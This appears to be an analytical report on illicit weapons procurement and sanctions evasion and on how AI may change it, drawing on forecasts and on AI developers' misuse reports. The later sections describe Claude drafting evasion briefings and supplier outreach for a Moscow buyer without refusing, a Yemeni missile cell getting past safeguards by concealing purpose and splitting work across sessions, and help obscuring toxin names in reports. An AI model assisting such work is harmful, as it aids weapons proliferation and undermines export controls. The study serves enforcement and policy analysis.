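A set of front companies is useful only if each one looks unrelated to the others. The UN Panel of Experts found that North Korea easily created fronts in offshore centres and Asian financial capitals through firms that set up and administer companies for clients. Making the fronts look unrelated is harder, because the same few people often run them and may reuse an address, a director or a filing agent.

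Investigators can start with a company they already suspect and search the registers for anything it shares with others. Arnold writes that tracing the real owners often depends on mistakes made in setting up the companies, on shared addresses, directors or service providers, and on patterns familiar from earlier cases. An error in a filing gives officials a reason to doubt a document they might otherwise accept, and if the same error appears in another company's papers, one person may have prepared both. A shared address proves little by itself, since one filing agent may register hundreds of unrelated firms at its own office.

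South Korea detained the Panamanian-flagged tanker Koti in December 2017. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions records, says the ship had met a North Korean vessel at sea on 9 December, probably to transfer oil. According to Arnold, the UN Panel found several errors in the Koti's registration and, by following them up, connected the ship to evasion networks that investigators had not known about. NK News reported that the company operating the Koti had links to several known Chinese weapons smugglers.

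The Koti went for scrap in 2020, but Sayari's *Understanding DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Public Records*, a blog post by a seller of corporate data, uses records to trace the ship's connections to a later case. A company that managed a different ship under investigation for sanctions evasion also managed a vessel whose owner had allegedly leased the Koti. That company told the UN Panel that it knew nothing of another firm's attempt to obtain a false certificate of registry. The records don't disprove this, because two companies can share a business partner innocently. The Koti carried fuel, but networks that supply weapons parts leave similar traces in the registers.

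The Panel established that a Polish labour contractor employed North Koreans under an agreement with a trading company that had sold missile spare parts to Egypt. Polish labour inspectors later found 19 North Korean workers at a shipyard that also served foreign navies. The yard had hired them through a second contractor. The Panel found that the same people appeared to run both contractors, the first of which was by then in liquidation. A check of the second company's name alone would have missed the connection.

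Investigators can use physical evidence to trace parts even when the paperwork is false. A North Korean reconnaissance drone that crashed in South Korea in 2017 had an engine and autopilot from the same manufacturers as one that had crashed in 2014. The North Koreans had erased the serial number this time, which made the purchase harder to trace, but the Panel could still identify who had made the parts. Customs officers have also intercepted goods in transit, including American sniper bullets that Estonia stopped on their way to Russia. In an undercover operation, a Yakuza leader who pleaded guilty in January 2025 had tried to sell uranium and plutonium from Myanmar to a supposed Iranian general who was really an associate of an undercover American agent.

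The Treasury's summaries usually describe what a defendant did but seldom what first raised suspicion, so it is hard to tell how many cases began with a paperwork error rather than a tip or an intercepted message.

Mistakes also matter only if someone is looking for them, so an error in a North Korean front company's papers became less likely to cause trouble when the Panel ended. Private researchers and data firms can do some of the same matching, but they have no UN mandate, and governments can ignore their letters even more easily.

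### Open sales from China

Exporters of drone parts in China once mislabelled some shipments to avoid American and European sanctions, but in many cases they no longer bother to hide the trade. That is the judgement of former Treasury officials and weapons analysts interviewed for Hindustan Times' *China is still supplying drone factories in Iran, Russia despite U.S. sanctions*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report from 2026. Chinese customs data are consistent with this, showing hundreds of containers of dual-use goods going to Russia and Iran under descriptions such as engines, computer chips and gyroscopes.

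The timing of the exports makes a civilian explanation less likely. Chinese exports of fibre-optic cable jumped in late 2024, shortly after Russia successfully used cable-guided drones to counter Ukrainian jamming. They rose more sharply after a Ukrainian attack in April 2025 disabled Russia's main domestic supplier. Exports of cable and batteries to Iran rose in the two months after its war with Israel in June 2025.

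In March 2026 a small Chinese company sent a marketing email that offered an engine used in attack drones and expressed sympathy for Iran. The email apparently went by accident to a research group that tracks Iranian weapons procurement. The company's representative said it had sold no engines to Iran or Russia and was trying to sell to civilian customers in China. Its website was available in English, German, Russian and several other languages, but not in Chinese.

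Sellers like this rarely deal in dollars, so American sanctions have little effect on them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry says that China consistently enforces its controls on dual-use exports, but one former American official said that China had ignored the diversion of Western parts even after repeated public exposure. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a network that it said had supplied Iran with missile propellant ingredients. According to the Treasury, the network's shipping company had been under US sanctions since 2019. When the supplier's government tolerates a sale, the buyer has little to conceal, so a more convincing forged certificate would help it almost not at all.

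North Korea's banking also depends on friendly governments. Its bankers worked in 14 countries in 2016 and four in 2024, and by late 2025 the Treasury knew of them only in China and Russia. Pressure on host governments therefore worked in most places, but from 2023 to mid-2024 bankers in China and Russia still handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Russia's central bank also arranged a channel through a bank in South Ossetia, a Russian-occupied region of Georgia, to give sanctioned North Korean banks access to the international financial system.

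Drones consist almost entirely of common parts, and a factory can often use a worse battery or motor. Components for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles are rarer and easier to trace, so buyers still have to deal with the few firms that make them. Chinese firms that openly sell drone batteries could not necessarily supply a uranium enrichment plant. Supporters of sanctions argue that sanctions still raise costs and push buyers towards inferior parts. A former Treasury official pointed to reports of Russian-made drones falling out of the sky, which may support this, but drones can fail for many reasons.

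### The Nvidia chip case

An American chip-smuggling case gives a rare measure of how much one group can move. In October 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling advanced Nvidia AI processors, which need a US licence for export to China. According to the US Justice Department, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

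Neither the Justice Department's account nor the procurement cases in the Treasury's assessment mention any use of AI by the smugglers. That is only weak evidence that nobody used it, since prosecutors had no need to say how a defendant drafted an email or an invoice. The Justice Department's account does show that a group could attempt smuggling on this scale in under a year with ordinary false paperwork.

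The $160 million total is a poor guide to how easily a weapons program could buy specialised equipment, because a large quantity of a common product is easier to smuggle than a tiny quantity of a suspicious one. Advanced processors cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so $160 million buys perhaps a few thousand. They are standard products with many legitimate buyers, so an order for them does not reveal a weapons use. By contrast, the manufacturer that received Iraq's small capacitor order in 1988 recognised its purpose from the specifications.

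### Which obstacle matters most

No single obstacle limits all three countries. The main limit depends on what the buyer wants and who can sell it.

| Purchase | Main obstacle | Effect of less paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment that few foreign firms make | Supplier vigilance: the order has to make sense to an engineer | Helps with the correspondence, but not with an order that has no plausible civilian use |
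| Common Western electronics resold through third countries | Mistakes that connect one front company to the next | Could help, though new companies are already cheap |
| Drone parts made in China | Price and quality, because political protection removes most of the need to hide | Little |
| North Korean payments abroad | Political protection: a country where its bankers can work | Little, unless a bank accepts a false customer |
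| Many companies, accounts and ships run at once | Labour, and the mistakes that overworked people make | Probably the most |

The last row rests on the weakest evidence. Arnold considers staff time one of the more important limits on evasion, because someone has to complete and maintain every company's filings. This is plausible, but the cases suggest that networks can often hire the people they need. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned a group of Hong Kong front companies associated with a Tehran trader who supplied Iran's drone and missile programs. A year later it sanctioned an entirely new set, according to Hindustan Times. The gap is the time the Treasury took to act again, and the trader may have replaced his companies within weeks, in which case staff time hardly limited him.

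Money is rarely the main obstacle to buying parts. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in digital assets from a single exchange in February 2025, far more than the cost of most purchases in the public record. North Korea's difficulty is turning such money into a payment that a seller's bank will accept.

Supplier vigilance is probably still the most important obstacle to buying nuclear equipment illicitly, though there are few recent cases to test this. Iranian agents used to send dozens of enquiries to Western manufacturers while claiming to be in countries outside the embargo. Sending more enquiries can help a buyer find a careless firm, but a small team has the labour to send only so many. The firm also has to make the right part and believe the customer. If only two or three firms make the part and each knows its usual customers, more enquiries may just give them more chances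 to report one.

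## What analysts expect AI to add at each step

Arnold expects AI to take over much of the clerical work in a procurement network. His May 2026 RUSI paper covers how weapons programs raise money and buy goods. Between June and November 2025, he interviewed AI experts, talked informally with people at intergovernmental organisations and elsewhere, and read UN reports, academic studies and consultancies' trend reports. His methodology note gives no number of interviews. In many of his predictions, he assumes that AI use will keep growing.

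### What the forecasts rest on

Arnold separates AI-assisted evasion, in which a model helps with single tasks and people run the scheme, from AI-enabled evasion, in which AI runs the whole scheme. He thinks evaders are moving quickly towards AI-enabled evasion, and that governments and companies will have to adapt over the next three to five years. He doesn't always keep to the distinction. For example, he describes North Korean IT workers' use of AI to write résumés and disguise their faces in live job interviews as AI-enabled, although a person still had to sit the interview and then do the job.

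His executive summary also makes a stronger claim than his chapters. In the summary, he writes that proliferators "are beginning to use adversarial AI", meaning AI that tests or misleads other automated systems, to find weak points in screening. In the chapter on adversarial AI, he calls its use against export controls only "one potential use case" and gives no example of anyone doing it.

The AI cases he documents mostly concern fraud and employment. In early 2024, criminals used an AI-generated video call to trick a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup into sending them nearly $27 million. Malware called GoldPickaxe targeted bank customers in Southeast Asia. Criminals can pay $200 for a language model that will write phishing emails and ransomware. North Korea, the only weapons state among the examples, has used AI for phishing and for getting its IT workers hired. *Beware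 the Robots*, Arnold's 2025 commentary for RUSI, adds Iranian phishing campaigns, but none of these cases involves a machine tool, a controlled chemical or a missile part.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which collected cases from governments, was more cautious. According to its *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), countries had identified AI as a challenge for sanctions enforcement, but the evidence was "too nascent to draw conclusions" and there were few case studies. Arnold complained in his commentary that this showed a lack of forward thinking. The two positions are compatible, because FATF was describing the evidence it had, while Arnold wanted governments to prepare before more arrived. The evidence would also be thin if evaders were using AI well, because a bank clerk can't tell whether AI wrote a convincing forged invoice.

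A few months later FATF approved a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, whose cases again come mostly from fraud. In one, a finance chief sent $25 million after a faked video conference with senior executives. This is so similar to the Arup case that it may be the same one. In another, fraudsters used the likenesses of well-known presenters in a fake news broadcast to promote shares in a bogus company. Sanctions evasion appears in one of four "scenarios". FATF says that several of these draw on real cases but does not say which, so the sanctions scenario cannot count as a reported case.

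*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, September 2025) covers the whole path to a weapon, from research to delivery. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published the study, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded it. Over a year, Bajema and Zarka interviewed specialists, surveyed them with about 150 questions and held a workshop. They chose expert opinion because most of the literature was speculative and there were few historical cases to analyse. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the core nuclear questions, 29 to 53 the biological ones and 17 to 34 the chemical ones. Most respondents were from the United States and allied countries.

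These respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser" that most helps those who already have expertise and resources. This is less reassuring about governments than about terrorists, because a state weapons program has engineers who can check a model's answers. The respondents expected the largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation, rather than in procurement.

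Bajema and Zarka also ask whether a weapons program would use AI at all. AI costs money and carries its own risks, and a rational buyer would first ask whether the old method already works. Their interviewees pointed out that most non-state actors and many states stick with familiar methods. Arnold's counterexample is North Korea, which began using cryptocurrency around 2016, several years before enforcement caught up. It had a strong reason to do so because it was losing access to banks. A buyer who can already get a false certificate from a broker has much less reason to switch to AI.

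### Finding sellers and substitutes

A buyer has to find out who makes a part and write to them convincingly, often in a foreign language and about a product he doesn't fully understand. Arnold expects AI to reduce the time and technical knowledge this takes by gathering public information about a company and its staff and tailoring messages to each recipient. An employee might then help a scheme without knowing it. He says AI will "probably" improve this kind of recruitment, but his evidence that Iranian agents sent enquiries in bulk comes from cases without AI.

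Experts in the Vienna survey thought generative AI could help somewhat with procurement for biological and chemical weapons, by identifying companies and helping a buyer pose as a legitimate customer. They expected suppliers' existing screening to limit the effect in biology, and poor data and models' tendency to invent facts to limit it in chemistry. The survey took place no later than 2025, so invented facts may be less of a problem now.

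There is less expert evidence on acquisition for nuclear weapons. Bajema and Zarka asked respondents about acquisition for all three weapon types, but their overview of the nuclear answers covers only design, production and engineering. In the main text they write that AI "can aid in covertly sourcing or diverting materials" but do not elaborate. Their table of possible uses has an entry for generative AI in nuclear acquisition, but it repeats the research entry word for word, apparently by mistake. This gap matters because nuclear programs have historically been the most dependent on a few foreign manufacturers.

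Neither Arnold nor Bajema and Zarka say much about substitute parts. A model could plausibly read product literature faster than an engineer and suggest candidates, but someone still has to test whether a substitute works in the machine. The Vienna interviewees thought that anyone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. That describes Libya better than Iraq, whose team could have rejected bad suggestions. AI also can't add sellers when only a few firms make a part.

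### Creating and running front companies

Arnold is most specific about company administration, where he expects AI to relieve the shortage of staff. He writes that AI can now generate different-looking registration details for many companies and maintain a simple website for each. It could also carry out small transactions so that the companies look active. Some could lie dormant until the network needs them, for instance after a new sanctions decision. He reports no network that has used AI to generate registration details.

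He also suggests that AI could design ownership structures "mathematically optimised for obfuscation". Optimising requires a measure of success, so the designers would need to know what investigators look for. They could learn some of this from past reports, but much less about what a bank or an intelligence service is looking for this year.

Even with a text generator, somebody has to accept a company's filing and open its bank account, and in many places a real person has to pass an identity check. Arnold accepts that networks will still need middlemen and countries with strong company secrecy, and that in the short term AI mainly changes the networks' speed and scale.

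The reported evidence closest to front companies concerns identity checks. Authorities in one country told FATF that criminals had combined stolen identity documents with their own details to create partly invented identities, then used deepfakes to pass facial recognition and open bank accounts. A procurement network could use the same technique for a company director, although the cases FATF describes involve fraudsters.

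However, FATF also reports a case in which similar images led a bank to conclude that a business was probably fictitious. The bank noticed odd transactions by the company and asked for photographs of its premises. Its software found that the background closely resembled that of a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. FATF does not state that AI made the photographs, but the case shows that fakes from a common source can share features, much as front companies set up by one clerk can share an address. Whether AI removes such links or adds new ones depends on how carefully the network uses it.

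### Producing trade documents

A shipment's invoice, packing list, certificate of origin and bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods) should agree. A forger working by hand may get a weight or a company name wrong on one of them, and investigators often start from such inconsistencies. Arnold writes in his commentary that generative AI can produce whole sets of false shipping papers that agree with each other. He worries that it could produce convincing documents in bulk and overwhelm checks that people still do mostly by hand.

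His evidence for current use concerns identity documents rather than trade documents. The US Treasury's financial intelligence unit received more reports of suspected deepfakes from 2023 onwards, often involving the identity documents that banks use to decide whether a customer is real. An invoice for a pump has to convince other people, including customs officers, who may have the pump in front of them. FATF calls the use of AI to make false invoices and invent trading firms "conceivable", which fits the public evidence so far.

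AI should be good at making a set of documents consistent with each other. It is harder to make them match things the network doesn't control, such as the carrier's own log or the weight of the crate. Arnold is right that this difficulty protects less than it might, because banks and licensing offices can seldom inspect the goods or contact a document's supposed issuer.

A program buying a handful of specialised machines may gain little from better documents, because earlier networks could get the papers they needed cheaply through brokers. AI could make more difference to a network that moves hundreds of ordinary shipments and needs a new, matching set of papers for each.

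### Classifying goods

Checking a product against the control list is separate from declaring its customs code, a number countries use to sort goods for duties and statistics. Arnold is mainly concerned with the customs code. Few people know the codes, tariffs and enforcement habits of many countries, but AI could combine this knowledge to find the false description least likely to attract attention.

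He calls the more advanced version "dynamic misclassification", in which software changes the declared description as the risk changes. He presents each step only as a possibility, writing that AI "could feasibly" do the analysis, that the capability "could evolve", and that a system "could then select" a description. He cites no case. He notes that companies sell detailed shipping data and that governments publish enforcement statistics, so some of the data needed is available.

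Published seizures are a poor guide to the chance of getting caught, because they show only what officers found and nobody has a count of the illicit shipments they missed. Officers also choose which crates to inspect partly on unpublished intelligence. If a shipment's description changes between ports, two customs services may hold contradictory records.

An honest manufacturer classifies its own product, and a distant buyer can't change that classification. The buyer can misdescribe the goods only after a middleman has taken delivery, or if the seller is complicit. AI advice on classification would therefore not help a buyer obtain an item that the manufacturer refuses to sell.

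### Paying

A person can manage only so many accounts and transfers, and repeated habits make the transfers easier to trace. Arnold expects AI to control large numbers of cryptocurrency wallets and vary the size and timing of payments. It could also adjust the use of mixers, services that pool many customers' funds to hide who paid whom. He describes sums moving through thousands of small transactions before anyone can freeze them. Most of these claims are about what AI could do, and his source for current practice is a blockchain analysis firm's post about cryptocurrency fraud.

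Automated laundering is older than capable language models. According to FATF, US prosecutors say that North Korean hackers stole nearly $250 million from an exchange in 2018 and that their partners laundered it through hundreds of automated transactions. A weapons program with competent programmers may not need a language model to do this. AI might still help by reacting to tracing attempts as they happen, but nobody has published a case of it doing so for a weapons program.

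North Korea also spreads its payments across accounts in other people's names. FATF reports suspicions that North Korean bankers control many illegally obtained debit cards from Chinese banks, in the names of hundreds of account holders. This limits the damage when the authorities find one account. The network reached this scale by obtaining enough real people's cards, which is a different kind of work from writing software.

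The end of the payment chain is even more physical. According to FATF, a broker converts North Korean IT workers' cryptocurrency earnings into ordinary money, withdraws it and hands the cash to an official, who stores it or deposits it in disguised accounts. AI could plan the transfers, but a broker must still be willing to deal with North Korea, and a bank must still accept the money.

### Handing over the whole scheme

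Arnold is more worried about agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, than about the help with single tasks described so far. Banks and company-formation services increasingly let other software use their systems directly. A person could give an agent a broad instruction to move money while avoiding detection, and the agent could manage companies, payments and correspondence together. FATF also lists automated laundering as a potential risk.

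Arnold argues that if an AI agent holds a scheme's records and contacts, the rest of the scheme might survive the arrest of the person who started it. Investigators have spent two decades looking for the key people in a network, because a criminal organisation depends on trust and may need months to replace someone important, whereas a copy of a software agent can take over at once.

An AI agent could keep moving cryptocurrency after its operator's arrest, but it couldn't collect a crate from a warehouse or persuade a freight forwarder who has just read about the arrest. It also needs rented computers and accounts, which an investigator can trace or a provider can close. An agent could best replace an arrested operator in the parts of a network that were already entirely digital, and procurement has relatively few of those.

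### Whether scale overwhelms enforcement

Arnold thinks the main danger is scale. In RUSI's *Beware the Robots*, he notes that Ocean Maritime Management, one of North Korea's largest evasion networks, used dozens of shell companies. He says AI could feasibly create hundreds or thousands of such networks. But more activity also gives investigators more to find.

Suppose a program needs *n* deliveries. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and exposes the network with probability *q*, whether or not it succeeds. The program then needs about *n/p* attempts on average, and its chance of staying hidden throughout is roughly (1 − *q*)^(*n/p*). The numbers below are invented to show how these quantities interact and are not estimates of the real odds.

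| Invented case | Deliveries needed | Success per attempt | Exposure per attempt | Attempts | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 0.5% | 200 | 37% |
| More attempts succeed | 100 | 80% | 0.5% | 125 | 53% |
| More succeed, but exposure doubles | 100 | 80% | 1% | 125 | 28% |
| Twice the deliveries | 200 | 50% | 0.5% | 400 | 13% |
| Twice the deliveries, exposure halves | 200 | 50% | 0.25% | 400 | 37% |

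If AI raises the share of attempts that succeed, the network needs fewer attempts and is less likely to be exposed. This gain disappears if the chance of exposure per attempt rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%, and above that the network is worse off. When *q*, the chance of exposure per attempt, is small, the chance of staying hidden depends almost entirely on *nq/p*, where *n* is the number of purchases needed and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A program that doubles its purchases must therefore halve *q/p* to keep the same risk.

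Arnold in effect predicts that *q* will fall as activity rises. This could happen if, for example, an office has staff to investigate only 50 suspicious companies a year. It will investigate 50 whether there are 500 or 5,000, so each company's risk is lower when there are more. The last row of the table shows a similar case, in which the network doubles its deliveries and is no easier to find. The argument is strongest for company registers and bank alerts, where a few officials have many records to check.

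It is much weaker for specialised equipment. A manufacturer of vacuum pumps judges the enquiries that reach it, so false companies elsewhere don't add to its sales engineer's workload. More enquiries to the same few firms could raise *q*, especially if those firms share information. Volume can also attract attention by itself. FATF describes a construction-machinery company in Senegal with North Korean owners that cashed an unusual number of cheques, worth over €300,000. The bank investigated and found that the parent company in Pyongyang was on the UN sanctions list, and the company lost access to its assets.

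In the model, exposure ends the whole network, which is often too harsh. Suppose the 200 attempts in the starting case are divided among ten groups that share nothing. Each group then has about a 90% chance of staying hidden, and on average the authorities find one of the ten. The chance that they find none is still 37%, but each discovery removes only a tenth of the network. Cheap, separate companies could make this arrangement easier to run, which is probably the best argument for Arnold's concern. The groups would still have to be separate in practice, with different bankers and shipping agents and no shared customer whom a captured middleman could name.

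## What AI developers have caught users doing

Arnold could not identify a buyer who had used AI to obtain restricted equipment, but a few months after his study came out, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published such a case. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts the company closed between December 2025 and August 2026 for misuse ranging from hacking to fake dating apps. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons, and one of those is mainly about buying goods.

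AI developers can sometimes read a buyer's emails while the buyer is still writing them, a stage of procurement that other investigators rarely see. They usually lose sight of the scheme once the buyer sends the emails. UN panels and customs services usually start from a crashed drone, a ship or a suspicious filing and work back to the buyer.

### A purchasing office in Moscow

The account belonged to someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, an engineering organisation that develops equipment, often for the military. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably Russian government bodies and defence firms. The buyer cited contracts with such customers for some orders, but Anthropic could not confirm who was behind the others.

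Three of the buyer's five projects involved foreign goods: German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields; several thousand wafers for the kind of solar cells that spacecraft use; and oxygen systems for aircrew. The buyer said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. The other two projects were a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit and a purchase of computer and encryption systems through Russia's state platform for defence orders. Anthropic does not connect any of these goods to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to missiles.

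Claude looked for intermediaries outside Russia, drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and wrote tender specifications. The emails presented the buyer as a foreign-outreach employee of an unnamed research organisation. Claude also analysed a grey-market channel that Russian importers used and worked out how much each middleman added to the price. It worked with software that operates a web browser to collect prices for about 40 items per tender and merge them into the office's spreadsheets. It also drafted letters about deliveries, including one that changed the recipient of an order the buyer said had already shipped.

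Anthropic does not mention Claude refusing any of this. The company says that weapons-related purchasing is hard to identify because each request looks mundane. Requests for quotes do look mundane, but the buyer told Claude what the purchases were meant to evade, at least in the sessions where Claude helped write briefings for the buyer's director. Those briefings cited the European controls, said that direct supply was blocked, and described the plan as a way around the rules.

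Anthropic says it detected breaches of its usage policy and of its ban on users in Russia, which the buyer had got around with a VPN (a service that hides a user's location). It then closed the account and added monitoring to catch attempts to open a new one. It does not explain what first drew its attention to the account.

Anthropic did not measure uplift in this case. It says only that the browser system completely automated work that would otherwise take a clerk a lot of manual effort. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to find and record each price (an invented figure), 40 items take ten hours, so an office that handles many tenders would save a good deal of time. Anthropic does not say whether any supplier answered an email that Claude drafted, or whether any magnetometers reached Russia. The order that had supposedly shipped is the only sign of a completed purchase, and Anthropic doesn't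 identify the goods.

The case supports Arnold's forecasts about finding and writing to sellers, though it involves only one office. In his terms this was AI-assisted evasion, because the buyer chose the goods and answered to a director. Anthropic mentions no invented companies, forged certificates or disguised payments.

### A search for a weapon's suppliers

A user in China who claimed to be a defence intelligence writer with a team of three asked Claude over dozens of sessions about directed-energy weapons, which attack targets with microwaves or lasers. One of the weapons, a vehicle-mounted microwave system for use against drone swarms, had become public only days earlier. According to Anthropic, the user wanted to identify the device that generated the microwaves and the company that made it, in order to reverse-engineer the weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese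 systems.

Someone had deliberately hidden a weapon's supply chain, so a user had Claude map the publicly reported ownership of its likely suppliers, much as sanctions investigators do with front companies. Claude also compiled a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave programs and drafted briefings intended for senior Communist Party, military or state security officials.

Anthropic reports no refusal and no attempt to buy the device. It says it detected and banned the account, but doesn't estimate how much the AI helped. It judged the user's methods to be on par with a state's, so the team could probably have done much of this without AI, though more slowly.

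### Weapons software and stolen designs

The other four weapons cases concern software. Anthropic found all four during internal investigations into suspected weapons development.

| Users, as Anthropic assessed them | Work done with Claude | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance and control software for a rocket and longer-range missiles | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
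| Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | Specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system | Repeated drafts for Chinese military approval |
| A small freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| A Chinese military-industrial researcher | Planning software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions, with targets in Taiwan as the default scenario |

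The Chinese anti-torpedo proposal was a bid to supply China's own navy, so it has little to do with illicit procurement. Of the six weapons cases, only the Yemeni one concerns a missile program. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through because the users hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions.

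Anthropic doesn't describe the cell using Claude to buy parts. But weapons programs also buy know-how abroad, as Iraq did from Karl Heinz Schaab. If a model can write flight-control code, a missile program may have one less foreign expert to recruit, and it gets the help without applying for a licence. It is unclear how good a substitute Claude was, since the users came back within hours of the failed test to find out what had gone wrong. In Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says models have become better over the past year at tasks such as optimising missile software, but he doesn't make the same claim about procurement.

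Theft is another way to get technology without a willing seller. Anthropic reports that hackers it links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard used Claude throughout their operations. According to Reuters, the US government has tied that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. After working on the kit for several days, they had the drone system's hardware parts list and knew which suppliers it depended on. Such a list would help a buyer find sellers, just as Khan's years in the Dutch centrifuge industry helped Pakistan's buyers.

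Anthropic also published five biological cases. One researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, and others worked on chikungunya virus, the virus family that includes smallpox, and venoms and toxins. One of them had Claude keep the identities of toxins vague in progress reports for a national research program. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Its safeguards restricted the bird flu researcher to weaker models, and it judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. All five cases involve research rather than buying equipment or materials, and Anthropic describes no nuclear or chemical weapons case.

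### North Korean IT workers

North Korea is the nuclear-armed state that appears most clearly in AI developers' reports on sanctions evasion, but the users involved were trying to get jobs. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes many accounts whose users held remote programming jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. Anthropic found accounts through public reporting on the schemes, and found more by exchanging information privately with other organisations.

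The users had Claude invent work histories, tailor résumés to particular vacancies, prepare them for interviews and help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code and answer colleagues. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 percent of the activity, general programming 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent and server-side programming 3 percent. About 80 percent of the use was consistent with the user already having a job.

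North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic says AI has removed that limit, because these users appeared unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. It inferred their lack of skill from what they asked, but people often ask a model for help with things they could do themselves. The lack of skill is still plausible, because the sample prompts, which Anthropic simulated, include questions about how to use an email program and what an emoticon means. But the company gives no figures showing that the number of workers has grown, and says only that each worker can now "likely" hold several jobs at once.

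OpenAI was more cautious about a similar group of accounts in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. It could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, but connected them to North Korea because their behaviour matched publicly documented schemes, citing work by Google and a US indictment of 14 North Koreans. The main operators automated résumé writing and drafted what looked like advertisements for contractors. Some of the contractors, possibly in Africa, posed as job applicants, and people in the United States were to receive the laptops that employers sent. OpenAI said it could not judge how well any of this worked.

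Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the IT workers in these schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programs. Some of that money may pay for parts, but neither company reports that the workers tried to buy any. A model can do much of a programmer's job for these workers, but that doesn't help a buyer satisfy a manufacturer who asks what a vacuum pump is for. A programmer can also deliver the work over the internet, through a laptop in an American home, whereas a pump has to get past customs to leave the country.

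The cases show that users who may work for North Korea can get accounts with American AI companies and use models to keep up an invented identity through weeks of ordinary correspondence. A purchasing agent would need to do both. Using AI also exposes these users' work to the developer. According to OpenAI, the operators had probably built AI into every step of their work, which let the company observe each stage and share what it learned with other companies and the authorities. The Moscow buyer took the same risk by drafting candid briefings with Claude.

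### OpenAI's later reports

Three OpenAI reports contain no procurement or sanctions-evasion case. The October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* contains seven case studies on malware, phishing, scams, surveillance and propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is mostly about scams and propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns, one about the cost of data centres and the other about American tariffs and technology policy.

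The closest thing to a front company in OpenAI's reports is Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong firm, which appears in the February report. It had a website and LinkedIn profiles for its staff. Users probably based in mainland China had ChatGPT draft emails in its name offering paid consulting work to American officials and policy analysts, perhaps to recruit them as sources. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone sent the emails. Arms export controls come up only in propaganda articles accusing a German weapons manufacturer of using a South African subsidiary to get around them.

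The absence of a procurement case is weak evidence that nobody used ChatGPT for procurement. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees involves requests that could be innocent or not, such as translating a text or building a website, so it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests. A buyer who behaves like an ordinary importer shows few such patterns, a difficulty Anthropic also reports.

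OpenAI also found in October 2025 that users mostly added AI to methods they already had. In the cyber cases, it saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new capabilities. Anthropic saw much more automation in its own hacking cases a year later, but the Moscow office fits the pattern OpenAI described. Its buyer used AI to speed up existing office work and to study an import channel that other traders had set up.

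One propaganda case bears on Arnold's forecast that AI will make front companies cheap. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but the agency had registered them all within ten weeks and hosted them together, which let Anthropic's investigators tie them to one account. AI made the articles cheap to produce, but investigators could still link the sites, as they can link front companies that share an address.

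A Russian-speaking criminal group had more success opening accounts. According to Anthropic, it automated sign-ups at exchanges and online marketplaces, including identity checks, and kept the verified accounts for later use. This resembles Arnold's idea of companies that lie dormant until a network needs them. But the group was after money, and a marketplace account is easier to open than an account at a bank that will handle payments for industrial equipment.

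### What developers cannot see

Developers' reports probably overrepresent careless users. The Moscow buyer was in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services, and wrote openly about evading trade controls. A middleman in a permitted country who asks for quotes and never mentions the real customer would be much harder to spot, and procurement networks already use such middlemen.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and it says they are not typical misuse. One procurement case in nine months therefore provides almost no evidence of how common such use is. For biology, the company searched 30 days of activity by institutions in adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It has not published a similar count for procurement, which would be difficult because millions of people ask models for help with quotes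 and invoices.

Attribution is also uncertain. Anthropic could not tie the anti-torpedo work to a particular organisation or verify the Russian drone team's claims of state funding. A developer may also know the user and institution but not the purpose of the work. When The New York Times asked Klein about the chikungunya research, which a military institute was to carry out, he said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

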